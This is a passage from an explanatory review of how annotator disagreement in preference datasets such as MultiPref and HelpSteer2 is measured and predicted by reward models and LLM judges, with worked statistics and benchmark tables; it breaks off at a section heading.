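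The first formula underestimates ambiguity, on average, when it uses the observed shares from a small sample. If the population is evenly divided, the true ambiguity is 0.50, but the estimates average 0.40 for samples of five and 0.475 for samples of twenty.

Klugmann and Kondermann therefore calculate a posterior for the ambiguity itself. They start from the Dirichlet posterior for the shares and work out how plausible it makes each level of ambiguity. Their formulas for the mean and variance give the following values under a uniform prior:

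| Answers | Ambiguity from observed shares | Expected ambiguity | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 yes | 0 | 0.31 | 0.15 |
| 20 yes | 0 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| 3 yes, 2 no | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 10 yes, 10 no | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.04 |

The two columns on the right separate real ambiguity from sampling uncertainty. After ten yes and ten no answers, a developer can be fairly sure people are divided, and more answers would change little. After five yes answers, the expected ambiguity is lower but much less certain, so another answer would tell the developer more. The street-image network cannot make this distinction for a new box, because its parameter total is always the same.

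With so few answers, the prior has a large influence. Under the uniform prior, the expected ambiguity is 0.56 before anyone has answered, which is why five unanimous answers still leave it at 0.31. Klugmann and Kondermann acknowledge that no prior is best for every purpose. They assume that all annotators answer according to the same probabilities, so the measure cannot show whether two groups of people disagree with each other. Annotators may choose "can't solve" to avoid effort, which would make easy tasks look ambiguous unless the developer checks for it.

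## Two preference datasets: can a reward model tell which pairs divide people?

For street images, a network trained on 20 answers per box could roughly sort clear boxes from contested ones. Preference datasets contain far fewer answers per item, and their creators often publish only the combined results. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) obtained the individual judgments behind two preference datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. They studied how often raters take opposite sides, why, and whether a reward model can predict it.

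MultiPref contains 10,461 pairs of responses to 5,323 prompts, according to *ResponseRank* (2025). Four raters compared each pair and called one response significantly better, slightly better or tied with the other. NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs. Three to five raters gave each response its own helpfulness score from 1 to 5. Zhang and colleagues turned these scores into preferences by subtracting one response's score from the other's. They counted a gap of 1 as a slight preference and a gap of 2 or more as a significant one.

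They define a pair as diverging if raters preferred opposite responses and at least one of those preferences was significant. By this definition, 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs diverge. A pair is strongly diverging if raters significantly preferred opposite responses, which happened on 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs. Preferences were collected differently for the two datasets, so the lower share of diverging pairs in HelpSteer2 doesn't necessarily mean that its raters were more alike.

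The standard public version of HelpSteer2 has only about 10,000 pairs because its creators removed those with high disagreement. Many of the contested pairs are therefore missing from the data that developers download.

### Why raters disagree

Zhang and colleagues read samples of diverging pairs and sorted the likely causes into ten categories. A pair can have several causes, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

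| Cause | Example | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | 356 or 53 words on whether to give a gold or silver necklace | 38% | 44% |
| Format | A numbered list or sections with headings | 20% | 32% |
| Underspecified prompt | Two readings of a request to pretend to be a database server | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | Two nonsense poems containing a bean recipe | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | A more or less technical account of Schrödinger's cat | 10% | 10% |
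| Errors | A wrong algorithm for a mathematical problem | 14% | 24% |
| Safety | Whether to describe ways of physically disciplining a pet | 16% | 0% |
| Two kinds of refusal | Different ways of rejecting a prejudiced question | 20% | 0% |
| Complying or refusing | Ideas for a video game about overthrowing a government | 5% | 4% |
| Capabilities | Whether to attempt a garbled sum | 4% | 4% |

Length is the most common cause of disagreement in both datasets, and format and underspecified prompts are also common causes. Errors contribute to only 14% of the diverging pairs in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2. Disagreements over safety and two kinds of refusal appear only in MultiPref, which takes some of its prompts from a collection designed to provoke harmful responses. How common each cause is therefore depends on the prompts as well as the raters.

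The cause of a disagreement also affects what a developer should do. If raters split over a long and a short answer, more votes will measure how many people like detail, but a developer could instead set one policy on length for thousands of such pairs. If the prompt has two reasonable readings, the best response may be a clarifying question, which neither candidate asks. If a response contains an error, the developer needs someone who can check the facts, and a fifth vote from a rater who can't spot the error adds little.

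Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual preferences, with more than 75% of cases influenced by factors such as complexity, verbosity or an underspecified prompt. However, they inferred these causes from the text and did not ask the raters. When three of the researchers independently labelled new samples, their agreement was moderate (Cohen's kappas of 0.59 and 0.58, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). They could also attribute a split to a difference in length when one rater had actually clicked the wrong button.

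### What four votes can show

Even without such slips, four votes reveal little about a population. Suppose each rater must choose A or B, and start from the uniform prior. A 3–1 vote for A gives the posterior Beta(4, 2). The chance that most people favour A is then

1 − (5 + 1)/2⁵ = 0.81.

So there is almost a one-in-five chance that most of the population disagrees with the panel's majority. A 4–0 vote gives Beta(5, 1), and the chance that most people favour A rises to 1 − 0.5⁵ = 0.97. But the chance that more than 90% of people favour A is only 1 − 0.9⁵ = 0.41, so four unanimous raters are weak evidence that nearly everyone agrees.

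Sampling also causes some contested pairs to count as agreed in MultiPref, and some agreed pairs to count as contested. If the population divides 70–30 on a pair, four raters will still be unanimous 25% of the time. If it divides 95–5, the four will disagree 19% of the time. A model that predicted the exact population share for every pair would therefore still score imperfectly against these votes.

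### Taste, carelessness or no opinion

Carelessness could produce a good deal of disagreement on its own. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, model it as occasional coin flips, much as Christiano and colleagues did. Even when everybody would prefer the same response, four raters who flip coins on one pair in five, and so err on one in ten, would give a mixed vote

1 − 0.9⁴ − 0.1⁴ = 34%

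of the time. MultiPref also allowed ties, and a diverging pair needs at least one significant preference, so this figure is not directly comparable with the 39% above. It does mean that frequent disagreement is not, by itself, evidence of different tastes.

A rater may also have no settled preference to report. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) searched for people who had judged nearly the same thing twice. They found 683 such repeats in PRISM, a dataset of ratings of chatbot responses. In 20% of these, the two ratings were at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

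The researchers then examined 44 cases in which a person had given the same response conflicting ratings. They judged that the person had no real opinion in 25 cases, had constructed a preference on the spot in 14, and had a genuine preference that had not yet settled in only one. These cases were chosen because the ratings conflicted, so they don't show how much disagreement in general comes from unstable opinions. A choice between two responses may also be steadier than a score out of 100, and Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people probably have stable preferences when one response is clearly better. To test this, developers would have to show raters some of the same pairs twice, which they rarely do.

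Other researchers treat disagreement mainly as noise. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, assume that every pair has one hidden true preference: A, B or a tie. For each rater, their method estimates how often the person gives each answer when each of the three is true. It starts with a guess about the raters' reliability, uses it to infer the true preferences, uses those to improve the estimates of reliability, and repeats until the results settle. Each pair then gets an agreement score of

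s = 1 − H,

where H is the entropy of the votes in bits, weighted by reliability and leaving out ties. With equally reliable raters, a 4–0 vote scores 1, a 3–1 vote 0.19 and a 2–2 vote 0. Pairs with low scores count for less in training, although even an evenly split pair keeps half of the maximum weight.

Huang and colleagues report better results than with standard training. This result doesn't show whether the disagreement was noise, because a split vote is weak evidence for either response whatever the cause. Their method has trouble distinguishing an unusual rater from a careless one. Someone who always prefers short answers when most people prefer long ones will often contradict the inferred truth and lose influence. Liu and colleagues instead propose checking whether raters are consistent with themselves, as people with firm but unpopular tastes can be.

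If lasting differences between people caused the disagreement, it might follow the lines between groups. Two of the four raters for each MultiPref pair were ordinary crowdworkers and the other two were experts. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, selected the 2,885 pairs on which the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and the two experts did as well. On 9.2% of these, the groups chose opposite winners. This looks like a clash between groups, but chance could produce it. If all four raters came from a single population that divided 80–20 on every pair, and nobody chose a tie, the share would be

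2 × 0.8² × 0.2² / (0.8² + 0.2²)² = 11%.

Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) present evidence for genuine plurality in *Hidden Consensus*, but it has a similar weakness. They asked 20 Malaysians to accept or reject responses to locally sensitive questions, with three responses and three people for each prompt. On 79% of 107 prompts, more than one response was each accepted by at least two people. But participants accepted 65% of responses overall, and accepting at random at that rate would produce the same result on about 80% of prompts. Participants' written reasons are more persuasive, because they give coherent practical or cultural grounds for some of the less popular responses.

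The strongest argument against carelessness as the main cause is that how much raters disagree depends on the question. Wang, He and colleagues (2026) found in *Diffusion Reward Models* that MultiPref's raters took opposite sides on 46% of pairs, counting slight preferences, when asked which response was better overall. When the same raters judged which response was less harmful, they agreed completely on 87% of pairs. Random answers would have lowered agreement on both questions, although a hurried rater might choose "tie" for harmlessness by default.

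### Testing reward models on contested pairs

If disagreement depends partly on the text, a reward model might learn to predict it. Zhang and colleagues measured how well models do this with the AUROC, the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen diverging pair a higher disagreement score than a randomly chosen agreed one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. For this test, they counted only strongly diverging pairs as positives.

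They trained models based on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open language model from Meta, and tested them on 500 held-out pairs from each dataset. They also tested two larger public reward models on MultiPref. For models that give each response a single score, they ranked the pairs by the gap between the two scores, since a small gap is the natural sign of disagreement. In the table, accuracy is how often a model favours the response that individual raters preferred.

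| Reward model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref AUROC | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 27 billion parameters | 65.1% | 0.49 | – | – |
| Nemotron, 70 billion parameters | 63.8% | 0.40 | – | – |
| Bradley–Terry, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.46 | 68.3% | 0.48 |
| Bradley–Terry, all votes | 64.8% | 0.44 | 67.8% | 0.49 |
| Score regression, combined ratings | – | – | 66.9% | 0.49 |
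| Score regression, all ratings | – | – | 67.5% | 0.48 |
| Mean and variance, winners only | 53.3% | 0.55 | 57.4% | 0.57 |
| Mean and variance, all votes | 66.4% | 0.62 | 68.4% | 0.58 |
| Distribution of 1–5 ratings | – | – | 65.9% | 0.65 |

Every single-score model did slightly worse than guessing. Their score gaps were, if anything, larger on contested pairs. Nemotron got 0.40, so a developer who reversed the rule and treated large gaps as a sign of disagreement would get 0.60, almost as good as the mean-and-variance model. Contested pairs may have larger gaps because two similar responses get similar scores and give raters little to disagree about, while a long and a short response get different scores and divide people. On HelpSteer2, the regression model trained on combined ratings gave average gaps of 1.57 points on agreed pairs, 1.34 on strongly diverging pairs and 0.86 on agreed ties.

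Training on every vote made the Bradley–Terry model less confident in general but did not teach it which pairs people would dispute. On MultiPref, the average probability it gave its preferred response fell from 0.79 to 0.67 on agreed pairs and from 0.66 to 0.58 on agreed ties.

### Two models that predict a spread

The mean-and-variance model gives each response a normal distribution of rewards, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The mean describes how good raters find the response on average, and σ describes how much they differ. For a pair, the difference in reward has mean μ_A − μ_B and variance

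σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B.

The correlation ρ accounts for raters judging similar responses alike. During training, Zhang and colleagues set it to the share of raters who called the pair a tie, multiplied by a tuned factor.

To connect this curve with the votes, they divide the range of differences into five parts. A difference between −0.5 and 0.5 means a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 a slight preference for A, and one above 1.5 a significant preference for A. Likewise, a difference from −1.5 to −0.5 means a slight preference for B, and one below −1.5 a significant preference for B. The area under the curve in each part is the predicted share of raters who give that answer, and training reduces the KL divergence between these predictions and the actual votes.

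Suppose A leads by 1 on average. If the standard deviation of the difference is 0.5, the model predicts that 68% of raters will slightly prefer A and almost nobody will prefer B. If it is 2, the model predicts that 40% will significantly prefer A and 11% will significantly prefer B. The strength of the votes therefore carries information about the spread. The earlier version in the table was trained only on which response won, so it lacked this information, and it was much less accurate. Fang and colleagues prove that votes for a winner alone cannot determine a reward's variance.

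To rank pairs by likely disagreement, Zhang and colleagues calculate

|μ_A − μ_B| − λ(σ_A + σ_B).

A small lead or a wide spread lowers the value, and a low value suggests a diverging pair. They chose λ, the weight given to the spread, using a separate development set of 500 pairs.

The best model on HelpSteer2 is simpler. For each response separately, it predicts what share of raters will give each score from 1 to 5. Training again reduces the KL divergence from the raters' actual scores, so this is label-distribution learning with five labels. The model ranks the response with the higher expected score first. To measure disagreement, Zhang and colleagues multiply the predicted share of 1s by the predicted share of 5s. The product is 0.09 if the model predicts 30% for each, 0.03 if it predicts 5% for 1 and 60% for 5, and zero if it predicts only 3s.

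This measure is designed to find responses that some people love and others hate. It could miss a pair in which both responses get middling scores but different people prefer different ones. It also needs a separate rating for each response, which MultiPref does not have, so the measure's AUROC of 0.65 comes from only one dataset.

### What an AUROC of 0.65 would cost

Zhang and colleagues point out that such a model costs less than several annotations for every pair. They do not calculate how many pairs a developer would still have to send to people, but the AUROC allows a rough estimate. Assume that the disagreement scores of strongly diverging pairs and of all other pairs follow two normal distributions with the same variance, perhaps after rescaling the scores. Let d be the distance between their means in standard deviations, and let Φ be the cumulative normal distribution. Then AUROC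 = Φ(d/√2), and the unrounded figure of 0.648 gives

d = √2 × Φ⁻¹(0.648) = 0.54.

To catch 80% of the diverging pairs, the developer must set the threshold 0.84 standard deviations below their mean. This is 0.30 below the mean of the other pairs, so Φ(0.30), or 62%, of the others also exceed it. If 15% of all pairs diverge strongly, as in HelpSteer2, the share that goes to people is

0.15 × 0.80 + 0.85 × 0.62 = 0.65.

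Using the model to choose pairs, the developer would pay people to label about 65% of them. Choosing at random would require labeling 80% to find as many strongly contested pairs. Only 19% of the pairs sent to people would be strongly contested, compared with 15% of the whole dataset. About 8% of the automated pairs would also be strongly contested.

| AUROC | Share of all pairs sent to people to catch 80% of strongly diverging pairs |
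|---|---|
| 0.50 (guessing) | 80% |
| 0.58 | 72% |
| 0.65 | 65% |
| 0.80 | 43% |
| 0.90 | 26% |

A developer willing to miss half of the strongly diverging pairs could send only 33% of pairs to people. This estimate depends on the shape of the two distributions and assumes that ties and mildly diverging pairs score like agreed pairs. The test was also small, with about 75 strongly diverging pairs among 500, so the AUROC has a standard error of about 0.04 and a plausible range of 0.58 to 0.72. The low end of that range corresponds to sending 72% of pairs to people, and the high end to sending 55%.

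Three to five raters often misjudge whether a population is divided, so 0.65 may understate how well the model finds real splits. But the calculation covers only splits between people and doesn't estimate how many automated labels would be machine errors.

### Attempts to find contested items in 2026

Wang, He and colleagues tested a newer kind of reward model, which draws many possible scores for each response, on the individual HelpSteer2 ratings. They checked whether the scores for a response fell into separate parts of the rating scale. For helpfulness, the scores separated in this way for 38% of responses whose human ratings differed by at most one point, and for 63% of those that received both low and high ratings.

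They do not report an AUROC. These two figures imply an AUROC of 0.63 if treated as the results of a yes-or-no flag, or about 0.68 if we assume two normal distributions. The comparison also leaves out responses with moderate disagreement and considers single responses instead of pairs, both of which favour the newer model. It supports the finding that models can detect disagreement, but doesn't show a clear improvement on the AUROC of 0.65.

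Work on other kinds of text gives mixed results. Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026), in *What Majority Labels Hide*, asked three native speakers of the relevant Arabic dialect to judge whether each of 6,731 YouTube comments was sexist. They trained some models on the share of votes for each answer and others to predict each annotator's answer. Neither method reliably identified the contested comments. Training on vote shares brought predictions closer to the annotators' votes on contested comments but made them worse on unanimous ones.

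Several models may give a better signal than one of which pairs divide people. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared different language models on text-labelling tasks and found that they disagreed much more on texts that had divided human coders. A developer could ask several models to label a pair and send it to people when the answers differ. This would need testing on preference pairs, where models trained on similar data might all favour long answers.

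### LLM judges rarely call a contested pair a tie

Many developers already use an LLM judge, a language model prompted to pick the better of two responses. If the judge declared a tie whenever people were likely to disagree, a developer could use its other verdicts and send the ties to human raters. Zhang and colleagues tested whether judges do this by using the judging prompt from Arena-Hard, a chatbot benchmark, and counting how often the judge picked a winner.

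| Pairs | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Raters agreed on a winner | 73.1% | 64.6% |
| Raters agreed on a tie | 42.6% | 51.9% |
| All diverging pairs | 73.8% | 57.3% |
| Strongly diverging pairs | 76.0% | 65.0% |

On MultiPref, the judge named a winner as often on diverging pairs as on agreed ones. On HelpSteer2, it named a winner somewhat less often on diverging pairs overall, but not on the strongly diverging ones. The judge's ties are therefore a poor way to identify contested pairs, though they do help identify pairs that people consider equally good.

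The judge also tended to favour particular sides in disputes over refusals. When raters were divided between complying with a request from a harmlessness dataset and refusing it, the judge chose the complying response 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. When both responses refused, it favoured the more elaborate one. Refusals that encouraged the user to seek professional help won 77% of comparisons with refusals that did not, and those that proposed some other solution won 74%. Refusals that plainly stated an inability to comply won 22%. Automating the labels for these pairs would teach a reward model one policy on refusals, although the raters had not agreed on any.

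The judge showed a similar preference on underspecified prompts. Scoring responses one at a time, it gave an average of 8.5 out of 10 to those that covered several readings of the prompt and 6.9 to those that asked the user to clarify.

Judges may also agree with some raters more than others. Jha tested three open-weight models on MultiPref, and all three agreed with the crowdworkers more often than with the experts, by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points. Response order had a larger effect, with the judges reversing their choice on 24% to 45% of pairs when the responses were swapped. A developer should therefore run each comparison in both orders, and could treat a reversal as a reason not to automate the label.

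*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) compared AI judges with human raters on three benchmarks, using matched baselines for both, and the humans did better overall. Some evaluations have suggested that judges match or surpass people on contested items, but any apparent advantage could come from unequal baselines or from how researchers selected the items.

Zhang and colleagues also used their rating-distribution model to look for contested prompts in WildBench, a benchmark of real user requests that uses an LLM judge. They averaged the model's disagreement score over responses from five leading language models and read the 50 prompts with the highest averages. On 21 of them, some models had complied and others had refused, and the judge preferred compliance every time. Another eight were underspecified. In six of these, one model had asked for clarification, and that model's response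 lost in five. The rating-distribution model can therefore find contested prompts, but they did not check how often the same problems occur among the remaining prompts, so it is unclear how much better it is than reading 50 at random.

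## Reward models that predict a distribution of scores

In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the model that best identified contested pairs had learned from several people's separate scores for each response. Most datasets give only one rating per response or the winner of each pair. Researchers have still used such data to train reward models that predict a distribution of scores. These models can't learn the distribution's width from differences between raters' scores, so the width has to come from another source, and that source determines whether a wide prediction means that people disagree.

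### Spreading a rating over its neighbours

Chen, Yuan and colleagues, in *Label Distribution Learning for Reward Model*, describe LDL-Reward-Gemma, a reward model with 27 billion parameters. Geng, who introduced label-distribution learning, is one of them. They released the model in early 2025 on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Their idea is that a rating of 3.5 also describes, to some extent, a response that deserves 3.4 or 3.6. Before training, they therefore replace each rating with a discrete Gaussian, a bell curve cut into steps:

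share of score s ∝ exp(−(s − rating)² / (2w²)),

where w sets the width. Suppose scores rise in steps of 0.5 and w is 0.5. A rating of 3.5 then becomes 40% for 3.5, 24% each for 3 and 4, 5% each for 2.5 and 4.5, and almost nothing elsewhere. A model that predicts 3 is now nearly right, whereas an ordinary classifier would treat 3 and 1 as equally wrong.

Smoothing an average score into a bell curve is a sensible way to handle a blurry scale, but the formula sets the spread regardless of how much raters disagree. Suppose five people all rate one response 3, and five others rate another response 1, 1, 3, 5 and 5. Both responses average 3, so both get the same bell curve, although the standard deviation of the actual ratings is 0 for the first and 1.8 for the second. Even if a model reproduced these training targets perfectly, its predictions would not show which response divides people.

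After one layer has learned to predict these distributions, Chen and colleagues train a gating layer on preference labels to learn how to weight them. The combined distribution yields a single score, which goes into the Bradley–Terry loss, so the preference labels do not directly teach the model how wide the final distribution should be.

*Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF* (2024) had already used a similar design, with a separate distribution for each attribute of a response, such as helpfulness. It describes each distribution by its quantiles, the scores that given shares of the distribution fall below, and takes a weighted average of matching quantiles across attributes. How a developer combines the attributes can create or remove a spread in the overall score. Suppose a response is certain to score 8 for accuracy and 2 for style, and both count equally. Averaging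 the quantiles gives a score of 5 with no spread, while averaging the distributions gives a 50% chance of 8 and a 50% chance of 2. The second result looks like a split between raters, even if they all agree that the response is accurate and badly written.

LDL-Reward-Gemma scored 95.0% on RewardBench, a standard test of whether reward models pick the better of two responses. It ranked second on the leaderboard Chen and colleagues show, 0.1 points behind the leader. Each RewardBench pair has one accepted winner, so the score measures how well the model ranks responses but not how well it predicts the spread of scores.

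*Z-Reward* (2026) trains a large teacher model to reason about an AI-generated image and then predict a distribution over score levels, which a smaller model learns to reproduce. Because the training data usually contain only one score per image, the paper describes this distribution as the model's uncertainty about neighbouring levels, not as an observed distribution of annotators' scores.

### Probabilities over nine grades

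*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) drops the smoothing rule and lets preference labels shape the distribution. Its model, the Ordinal Probabilistic Reward Model (OPRM), is a language model that reads a prompt, a response and scoring criteria, then grades the response from 1 to 9. The researchers take the probabilities that the language model gives to the nine digits and rescale them to add up to 1. If p_A(s) is the probability that response A gets grade s, then

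P(A preferred to B) = Σ p_A(s) × [p_B(1) + … + p_B(s − 1)], summed over all grades s.

The predicted probability that A is preferred to B is the chance that a grade drawn for A is higher than one drawn independently for B. If A is equally likely to get 6 or 8, and B equally likely to get 5 or 7, this chance is 75%. Training minimises the negative logarithm of this probability for the response that the rater chose. Each step shifts probability toward a grade of 9 for the chosen response and toward a grade of 1 for the rejected one, unless similar pairs in the data have the opposite effect.

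The formula counts a tie in grades as a failure to prefer either response. If OPRM gave both A and B a grade of 5 with 100% probability, each would have zero chance of winning, and any vote would produce an infinite loss. To fit an evenly divided vote, the model has to avoid ties. For example, it could give A a certain 5 and B an even chance of either 4 or 6, or of either 1 or 9. In both cases, each response has a 50% chance of winning and the loss is 0.69 per vote, the lowest possible for an evenly divided vote. The votes therefore cannot show whether opinions of B differ by two grades or by eight.

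The researchers also trained versions with a label of "good", "normal" or "bad" for each response, to tie the grades to absolute quality. These labels correspond to grades 7–9, 4–6 and 1–3. For general data, GPT-4o scored the responses, and the researchers corrected its labels where they could check an answer, as in mathematics. The table compares the 32-billion-parameter versions of OPRM with other models. PPE-Preference uses people's choices between two responses, PPE-Correctness tests whether a model can find correct answers, and RMB covers helpfulness and harmlessness.

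| Model | RewardBench | PPE-Preference | PPE-Correctness | RMB | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPRM | 91.3 | 63.9 | 66.1 | 75.6 | 74.2 |
| OPRM with quality labels | 88.9 | 64.6 | 67.3 | 74.8 | 73.9 |
| GPT-4o as judge | 86.7 | 67.1 | 57.6 | 73.8 | 71.3 |
| DeepSeek's Bradley–Terry model | 81.7 | 68.3 | 66.7 | 57.9 | 68.6 |
| Skywork, 27 billion parameters | 93.8 | 56.6 | 56.6 | 60.2 | 66.8 |

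OPRM has the best average, but these models differ in size and training data as well as method. In a fairer comparison, the same 32-billion-parameter network trained with the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss scored 1.1 to 2.1 points lower than OPRM across the benchmarks. On human preferences, both OPRM versions score about four points below DeepSeek's single-score model. Skywork scores 93.8% on RewardBench but does little better than guessing on people's actual choices, so a high RewardBench score does not guarantee that a model predicts human preferences well.

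The researchers argue that OPRM can represent disagreement because its distribution can have several peaks, one for each body of opinion. They did not test whether wide or two-peaked predictions coincide with contested pairs, so OPRM has no figure to compare with the AUROC of 0.65 for Zhang and colleagues' rating-distribution model. They also define disagreement narrowly, excluding pairs on which people prefer opposite responses. In their example, one annotator labels a pair "good" and "normal" while another labels it "good" and "bad". Both prefer the same response and differ only about how much better it is.

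Their labelling would have made such a test difficult. For role-play conversations, six experts graded the responses, and the researchers accepted a label only if at least two experts agreed on it. They kept that label but not the individual grades. For future work, they suggest letting a contested response carry several quality labels and rewarding the model for any grade within them. That would bring some measured disagreement into training, provided the labels came from people who had actually disagreed.

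### Two ways to get a 50–50 vote

The difficulty isn't limited to OPRM's formula. If 100 people compare responses A and B and each response gets 50 votes, three very different populations could have produced that result.

| What people think, on a scale of 1 to 9 | Vote | Grades for A alone | "How much better is your choice?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone gives both responses 5 | 50–50 | All 5 | No real difference |
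| Half give A 9 and B 1, half the reverse | 50–50 | Half 9, half 1 | Much better |
| Half give both 9, half give both 1 | 50–50 | Half 9, half 1 | No real difference |

In the top row, people are indifferent and choose at random, so a developer could use either response, and further votes would be wasted. In the middle row, two equal camps want opposite things, so rewarding either response will displease half the population.

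Asking people to grade each response separately distinguishes the top row from the middle one, but not the middle row from the bottom one, where some people grade generously and others harshly but nobody prefers A to B. To tell those two rows apart, the developer must either link each person's two grades or also ask, "How much better is the response you chose, or is there no real difference?" In the middle row, nearly everyone will answer "much better".

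Raters may exaggerate or choose the middle option to save time, so a developer could also repeat the question later. Someone choosing at random between two answers will repeat the original choice half the time. If ten people were all guessing, the chance that all ten would repeat their original choices is less than one in 1,000.

The extra question may improve ordinary accuracy too. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, found that reward models trained on finer-grained answers did better than those trained on a plain choice, both on data like their training data and on new kinds of data. Including a certain proportion of tied pairs also helped. The gain may not last, since Meta found with Llama 3 that the benefit of preference strength shrank with scale. Even then, the answers would still be needed to tell whether raters are indifferent or divided.

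### Why votes cannot fix the width of a bell curve

The Gaussian reward model that Fang and colleagues start from is a simpler version of Zhang and colleagues' mean-and-variance model. A person's opinions of A and B are independent draws from two bell curves, and the person prefers whichever draw is higher, so

P(A preferred to B) = Φ( (μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose the means are 1 and 0 and the standard deviations 0.6 and 0.8. The square root is 1, and Φ(1) is 84%. Now double everything. The difference in means becomes 2, the square root also becomes 2, and the probability is still 84%. The same holds for every pair in the dataset, so no number of votes can show which set of values is right. Adding a constant to every mean changes nothing either, but the Bradley–Terry model shares that ambiguity, and it is harmless.

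Doubling every standard deviation doesn't change their order. A developer who only wants to send people the responses with the widest predicted score distributions could therefore do so without knowing the scale, as long as all the values came from one model. Fixed cut-offs and comparisons between models would be meaningless without a known scale.

A more practical problem is that votes on a single pair don't determine the standard deviations. Values of 0 and 1 fit the 84% vote as well as 0.6 and 0.8, and when the means are equal, any standard deviations give 50%. The votes constrain σ_A only if people also compare A with other responses. Suppose everyone agrees that response C is one point worse than A's average. If σ_A is 0.5, people will prefer A to C 98% of the time, but if it is 3, only 63% of the time. Preference datasets rarely contain enough comparisons for this. MultiPref, for instance,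 has about two pairs per prompt, so a network has to estimate σ_A from similar responses to other prompts.

### Two thresholds per response

Fang and colleagues solve the problem by adding information about single responses. They set two quality thresholds, τ₁ and τ₂, and record whether each response exceeds them, which amounts to calling it bad, normal or good. If q₁ and q₂ are the probabilities of exceeding the thresholds, and z₁ and z₂ are the points at which Φ equals q₁ and q₂, then

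σ = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂) and μ = τ₁ + σz₁.

There are two equations for two unknowns, so the answer is unique. The fixed distance between the thresholds sets the scale for σ. If every σ doubled, the model would predict more responses outside the thresholds than the labels show.

Suppose the thresholds are 3.5 and 6.5 on the scale of 1 to 9. If 5% of people call a response bad, 90% normal and 5% good, then z₁ is 1.64 and z₂ is −1.64, and the formulas give a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 0.9. If the shares are 45%, 10% and 45%, the mean is still 5 but the standard deviation is 11.9, even though grades between 1 and 9 cannot have a standard deviation above 4. The formula overshoots because a bell curve peaks in the middle, so it must be very wide to put only 10% of people there. The high standard deviation correctly shows that people are divided, but a single bell curve cannot describe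 two opposing groups.

The thresholds also don't show whether the people who love A are the ones who hate B. The formula assumes that opinions of A and B are independent, so it treats the opposed camps the same as the mix of generous and harsh graders. Zhang and colleagues' model can distinguish the two cases through its correlation term.

In a simulation, Fang and colleagues drew both the votes and the threshold labels from known bell curves. The model recovered the curves' means and standard deviations. It still outperformed the plain Gaussian model when the researchers randomly changed up to 40% of the threshold labels.

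The real datasets had no human threshold labels, so the researchers took them from a Skywork reward model with 3 billion parameters and two versions of DeepSeek-V4, a large language model. The DeepSeek models scored each response from 1 to 10 on six qualities, including factual correctness and clarity. The researchers combined the six scores into one and set the thresholds so that the lowest quarter of responses counted as bad and the highest quarter as good.

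This changes what the standard deviation means. The proof assumes that each threshold label reflects one person's opinion, so labels vary when people disagree. A judge model set to give its most likely answer returns one verdict per response. If the network learns a wide curve from these verdicts, that is probably because it cannot predict the judge's score from the text, and people may still agree completely about the response.

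Fang and colleagues also discarded information from the votes before training. They counted a tie as half a vote for each side and ignored how strongly raters preferred a response. A pair with one vote for A and three ties therefore gets the same label, 62.5% for A, as a pair with two votes for A, one for B and one tie. They also dropped pairs labeled exactly 50%, which removed both the clearest cases of indifference and the most evenly divided votes.

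The table shows how often models based on an 8-billion-parameter Llama network picked the accepted winner after training on MultiPref or HelpSteer2.

| Reward model | MultiPref: RewardBench | MultiPref: PPE-Preference | HelpSteer2: RewardBench | HelpSteer2: PPE-Preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, majority labels | 69.0% | 59.9% | 85.1% | 60.0% |
| Bradley–Terry, vote shares | 72.6% | 60.4% | 87.1% | 60.4% |
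| Gaussian, no thresholds | 78.3% | 60.9% | 88.2% | 60.4% |
| Gaussian, Skywork thresholds | 82.9% | 61.3% | 88.0% | 61.5% |
| Gaussian, DeepSeek-V4-Pro thresholds | 80.7% | 60.5% | 88.8% | 61.8% |
| Gaussian, DeepSeek-V4-Flash thresholds | 83.1% | 61.0% | 87.6% | 61.3% |

Thresholds helped most on RewardBench after training on MultiPref, where they improved on the plain Gaussian model by 2 to 5 points. On PPE-Preference, which tests against people's choices, their effect ranged from a loss of 0.4 points to a gain of 1.4. Fang and colleagues found that the plain Gaussian and Bradley–Terry models performed about equally well with a 3-billion-parameter network, which fits their argument that predicting a variance helps little without further constraints.

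But the improvement may simply come from the skill of the Skywork model that supplied the threshold labels. On its own, that model scores 93.1% on RewardBench and 66.5% on PPE-Preference, far above every model in the table. Training on its labels passes on some of that skill, regardless of any effect on the variance. The comparison did not include a Bradley–Terry model trained with the same extra labels, which would have shown how much of the gain comes from a better-determined σ.

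Fang and colleagues show that the thresholds change the learned variances. In the plain Gaussian model, the mean and standard deviation were strongly correlated, as if the two outputs carried much the same information, and adding thresholds weakened that correlation. No one has tested whether the new standard deviations are larger for responses that people disagree about. That test would require threshold labels from several people per response, at least for a sample of responses.

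### A set of reward functions that votes like a crowd

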